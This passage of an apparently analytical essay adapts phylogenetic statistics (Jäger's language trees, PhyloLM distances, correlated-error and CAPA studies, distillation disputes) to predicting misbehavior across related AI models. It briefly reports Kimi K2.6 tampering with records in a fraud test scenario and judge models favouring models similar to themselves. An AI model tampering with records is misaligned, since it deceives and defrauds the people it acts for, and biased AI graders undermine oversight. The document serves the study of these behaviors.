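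Jäger fitted three kinds of equation to two data sets. One covers prefixes, suffixes and prepositions in 422 languages, and the other covers the number of sounds and the number of speakers for 1,182 languages. The table gives log-Bayes factors, which measure how well each equation accounts for the data relative to the best one.

| Equation | Prefixes and prepositions | Sounds and speakers |
|---|---|---|
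| Languages independent | −196 | −752 |
| Family effects | −27 | −133 |
| Family effects and tree | 0 | 0 |

Family effects alone account for more than four-fifths of the improvement in both cases. The rest is still decisive, because a log-Bayes factor of 27 corresponds to odds of about 500 billion to one.

Languages that use prefixes tend to have prepositions, but that could be only a difference between families. The family equation's estimate was too uncertain to rule this out, with a correlation of 0.50 within families and a 95% interval from −0.67 to 0.98. With the tree, the estimated correlation between changes in the two features was 0.35, and the interval, from 0.07 to 0.62, excluded zero.

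Resemblance may also fade at different speeds for different features. Jäger's estimates of λ imply that the part of the resemblance that follows the tree halves over about 5 typical branches for prefixes and about 14 for prepositions, though the estimates are too uncertain to establish that the two differ. An analyst of AI models will probably also need a separate λ for each behavior.

Jäger kept the family effects alongside the tree because the tree is less reliable above the level of families. The equivalent for AI models combines developer labels with measured distance:

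covariance of models i and j = τ²(dev) × same(i, j) + τ²(sim) × e^(−λ × d(i, j))

where same(i, j) is 1 if one developer made both models and 0 otherwise. If labels contain all the useful information, the estimate of τ²(sim) should be close to zero, and if measured similarity does, the estimate of τ²(dev) should be. Separating them requires pairs of siblings that behave differently or unrelated models that behave alike, because otherwise distance and developer are confounded.

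### Inferring a family tree from outputs

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, adapted a method from population genetics to measure distances between language models. Prompts take the place of genes, and a model's possible continuations take the place of gene variants. Yax and colleagues cut lines of mathematics or computer code off partway and had each model continue 128 of them, 32 times each. They compared only the first four characters of each continuation, because models divide text into tokens differently. The similarity between two models is

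S = Σ P₁(a|g) × P₂(a|g) / √(Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)²)

where P₁(a|g) is the share of the first model's continuations of prompt g that begin with characters a, and the sums run over all prompts and continuations. Suppose there is just one prompt with two possible continuations. One model picks them 75% and 25% of the time, and the other picks each half the time. Then S is 0.5 / √(0.625 × 0.5), or 0.89. The distance is −ln S, which is 0.11 here. With this distance, the correlation in the covariance formula becomes S to the power λ, so setting λ to 1 uses the similarity itself as the correlation.

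The researchers first tried the method on models derived from Mistral 7B, whose ancestry is public. It recovered the correct tree from the outputs of five of these models when given math prompts. With code prompts, it got the branching right but misplaced the root. The researchers then applied the method to 111 open and 45 closed models, and it largely grouped them into their known families.

To see whether distance predicts performance, Yax and colleagues fitted a regression to estimate an open model's benchmark scores from its similarities to other models. They tested it by holding out one whole model family at a time, the stricter test described earlier for scaling laws. Across six benchmarks and two sets of prompts, predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.68 on average, and the predictions accounted for about 48% of the variance.

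That is a good result for a method that uses about a tenth as many tokens as running MMLU. However, correlation doesn't measure whether predictions are too high or too low overall, so adding 10 points to every prediction would leave it unchanged. The researchers also report that the predictions explain 52% of the variance within families, but some families have very few models. In a family of five, predictions unrelated to the true scores would still have an average squared correlation of 25%. The average correlation within families, 0.64, is more convincing because unrelated predictions would average near zero.

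The method can't be used on a model that nobody can run, because it needs about 4,000 short continuations from each new model. Collecting these is cheaper than running the tests they replace. The method also works less well for models available only through a chat service, because the service adds hidden text to the prompt. In biology, common ancestors are usually extinct, but Mistral 7B is still in use, and the tree-drawing algorithm puts it at the end of a branch, next to its own descendants.

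Later work measured similarity in writing style. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five companies' models had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Telling apart four sizes of Qwen2.5 was harder, as one would expect for models from the same family, and accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. Most of the signal was in the choice of words, since shuffling them barely reduced accuracy.

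### Shared errors across developers

Models with distinctive styles can still make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models in three data sets: 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions on the Open LLM Leaderboard, 71 models answering 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, and 20 models rating how well résumés fit job descriptions in 1,800 résumé-job pairs. For the leaderboards, they measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. For the résumés, they measured the correlation between the models' deviations from human ratings.

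When two models both answered a question incorrectly on the Open LLM Leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, while random choices among the wrong answers would agree 13% of the time. On HELM, the figures were 60% and 33%.

Kim and colleagues then ran a regression on the pairs, with shared company, shared architecture and each model's accuracy as predictors. They also found more agreement between models of similar size. The accuracy row below combines their coefficients for the two models' accuracies and their interaction.

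| | Open LLM Leaderboard | HELM | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different companies, average accuracy | 0.398 | 0.602 | 0.653 |
| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 | +0.021 (not significant) |
| Same architecture | +0.076 | – | – |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate | +0.050 | +0.135 | +0.086 |
| Variance explained | 34% | 61% | 42% |

On the Open LLM Leaderboard, two models of average accuracy with the same company and architecture would give the same wrong answer to about 54% of the questions they both miss, which is 41 points above chance. Two that share neither would do so on about 40%, or 27 points above chance. So roughly two-thirds of the above-chance agreement between models with the same company and architecture also exists between models that share neither. On HELM, agreement rises six times as much when both models are accurate as when both come from the same company.

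The standard errors, some as small as 0.001, may be too low. The 349 models form 60,726 pairs, and each model appears in 348 of them. Ordinary regression treats those pairs as independent, which is the same mistake as counting many scales as many models. This matters less for the overall level of agreement, because every pair on the Open LLM Leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than chance.

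Agreement above chance doesn't prove common origin, though, because two unrelated models could both choose the most plausible wrong answer. Kim and colleagues note that accurate models may tend to choose wrong answers that are closer to correct, which could explain part of the trend with accuracy.

Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of all the questions. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. Grouping by developer would treat them as unrelated, even though they would count as near-copies by measured distance.

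### Correcting agreement for chance

Another measure of similarity uses all the questions, including those that models get right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from the fact that two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Their measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracies:

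κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

expected agreement = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) / (number of options − 1)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the two models assign to the correct answer. The observed agreement is the probability that the models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities. A κ of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and a negative value means they agree less often.

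For example, two models that are right 90% of the time on questions with four options have an expected agreement of 81.3%. If they agree on 88% of questions, κ is 0.36. Two models that are right half the time have an expected agreement of 33.3%, so their κ is the same if they agree on 57%.

Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, sorted into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on both sets of questions. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend, and the trend's cause remains unclear.

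The researchers excluded pairs of models from the same developer so that distillation wouldn't distort the results, but this doesn't rule out distillation between developers. If several developers trained their better models on answers from the same stronger model, that too would make similarity rise with accuracy.

Similarity can also distort evaluations in which one model grades another. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). After adjusting for accuracy, Goel and colleagues found that all nine graders they studied gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. An analyst who relies on one grader could therefore mistake its bias for a resemblance among the models it favors.

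### How much agreement among developers is worth

When models from several companies agree, it is tempting to count each company as a separate witness. If their errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent witnesses that n models are worth is

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, six models are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number of models is worth more than two.

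*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compares probability estimates from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three together provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent models. The correlation was almost unchanged, at 0.78, after excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

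The correlation exaggerates how many flaws the models share, because each error is the estimated probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three. Two forecasters who always say 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief. But the correlation is a fair measure of how little averaging the three forecasts would help.

How much evidence correlated models provide depends on the question. If six companies' models give the same answer, they may all have learned it from the same mistaken source, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right than it seems. Their agreement can still be good evidence of how a seventh company's model will answer if that company used the same sources, but it is poor evidence about a model trained on very different data. Similarly, if a behavior appears in models from six developers, that doesn't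 show that six separate approaches to training each led to it.

### Where distillation joins the branches

A family tree assumes that lines of descent never rejoin once they split. Distillation breaks that assumption because the student learns from a teacher outside its lineage, as the R1 distilled models did. Borrowing between neighboring languages causes a similar problem, which Jäger's tree doesn't account for.

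Suppose a student model's deviations have a correlation of 0.7 with those of its predecessor and 0.5 with those of a teacher from another company, and the predecessor and teacher are unrelated. On a tree, correlations multiply along a path. In any tree that matches both of the student's correlations, the predecessor and teacher must therefore have a correlation of at least 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35, even though the true value is zero.

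An equation with two parents avoids this:

u(student) = 0.7 × u(predecessor) + 0.5 × u(teacher) + e

The last term, e, is the student's own deviation and accounts for 26% of the student's variance. If the predecessor is 10 points above an average of 40% and the teacher is 20 points below it, the prediction is 40 + 7 − 10, or 37%. Using only the student's own lineage would give 47%.

It's hard to know which models need a second parent. In September 2026, three US security agencies published an advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale, while acknowledging that distillation itself is a legitimate technique. It also lists alleged teachers:

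| Student | Alleged teachers |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1 and V3 | 12 models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 | GPT-4o |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3 | Claude Fable 5 |
| StepFun's Step 4 | 9 models from Anthropic and OpenAI |

An analyst couldn't use these links directly in an equation. DeepSeek's list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out months after the original R1, so they could only have taught later versions. A list of teachers also doesn't show how much each one contributed.

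The Chinese government rejects the accusation. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reported that the foreign ministry urged the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to self-reliance. According to *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (Xinhua, 2026), the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that companies around the world use. The ministry added that some American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models, which would mean that influence also runs from Chinese models to American ones.

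Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. The resulting model combines an Alibaba base with training data from two OpenAI models, and its developer is a university.

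Sources disagree about how much such training matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. This is a disagreement about the teacher's weight in the two-parent equation, at least for capabilities.

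The weight may be very different for misbehavior. Sun and colleagues found that students can inherit a teacher's stylistic habits through synthetic training data, but developers usually choose examples to teach particular skills. The advisory names several Claude models among Moonshot AI's alleged sources for software engineering and mathematics. But in the Summer 2026 fraud scenario, Kimi K2.6 tampered with records far more often than any of the Claude models. One model in one scenario can't settle whether students inherit a teacher's restraint along with its skills, but this result gives no sign that they do.

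NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend that American companies subtly alter their models' responses to suspected distillers, so that student models trained on those responses improve less. Such a student would resemble its teacher less than the amount of its training data that came from the teacher suggests.

### Measuring one behavior to predict another

Measured similarity becomes circular if the analyst measures it on the behavior to be predicted. Suppose 24 models have the same true rate of some misbehavior and their observed rates differ only by chance. If an analyst defines each model's closest relatives as those with the most similar observed rates, relatives' rates will predict one another almost perfectly. The definition guarantees this result, so it is worthless as evidence.

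To avoid this circularity, an analyst has to compute the distance from different data. Jäger inferred the tree from words for 105 basic concepts and used it to study grammar and the number of sounds. Yax and colleagues took their prompts from data sets that weren't among the benchmarks they predicted. The analyst should also choose the distance measure before looking at the results, since trying ten measures and keeping the best one brings back some of the circularity.

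Using different data creates the opposite risk, that similarity on ordinary prompts has little to do with the behavior of interest, especially when that behavior is rare. Suppose two models always continue an ordinary prompt in the same way, except that one does something harmful once in a thousand times. Their similarity by the PhyloLM formula is 0.9999995, so the covariance formula would treat them as the same model.

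Successive releases can differ in this way. Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 would probably look closely related on ordinary prompts, even though their results in the sandbox tests were very different. Keeping the individual deviation e(i) in the equation partly solves this, because it allows two models at a distance of zero to have different rates.

Researchers can leave out one model at a time to test whether distance predicts misbehavior better than developer labels do. Measuring the distances as in PhyloLM would take about 49,000 short continuations for the twelve models in the Summer 2026 experiment. However, nearly all of them are chat models, for which this distance is least reliable.
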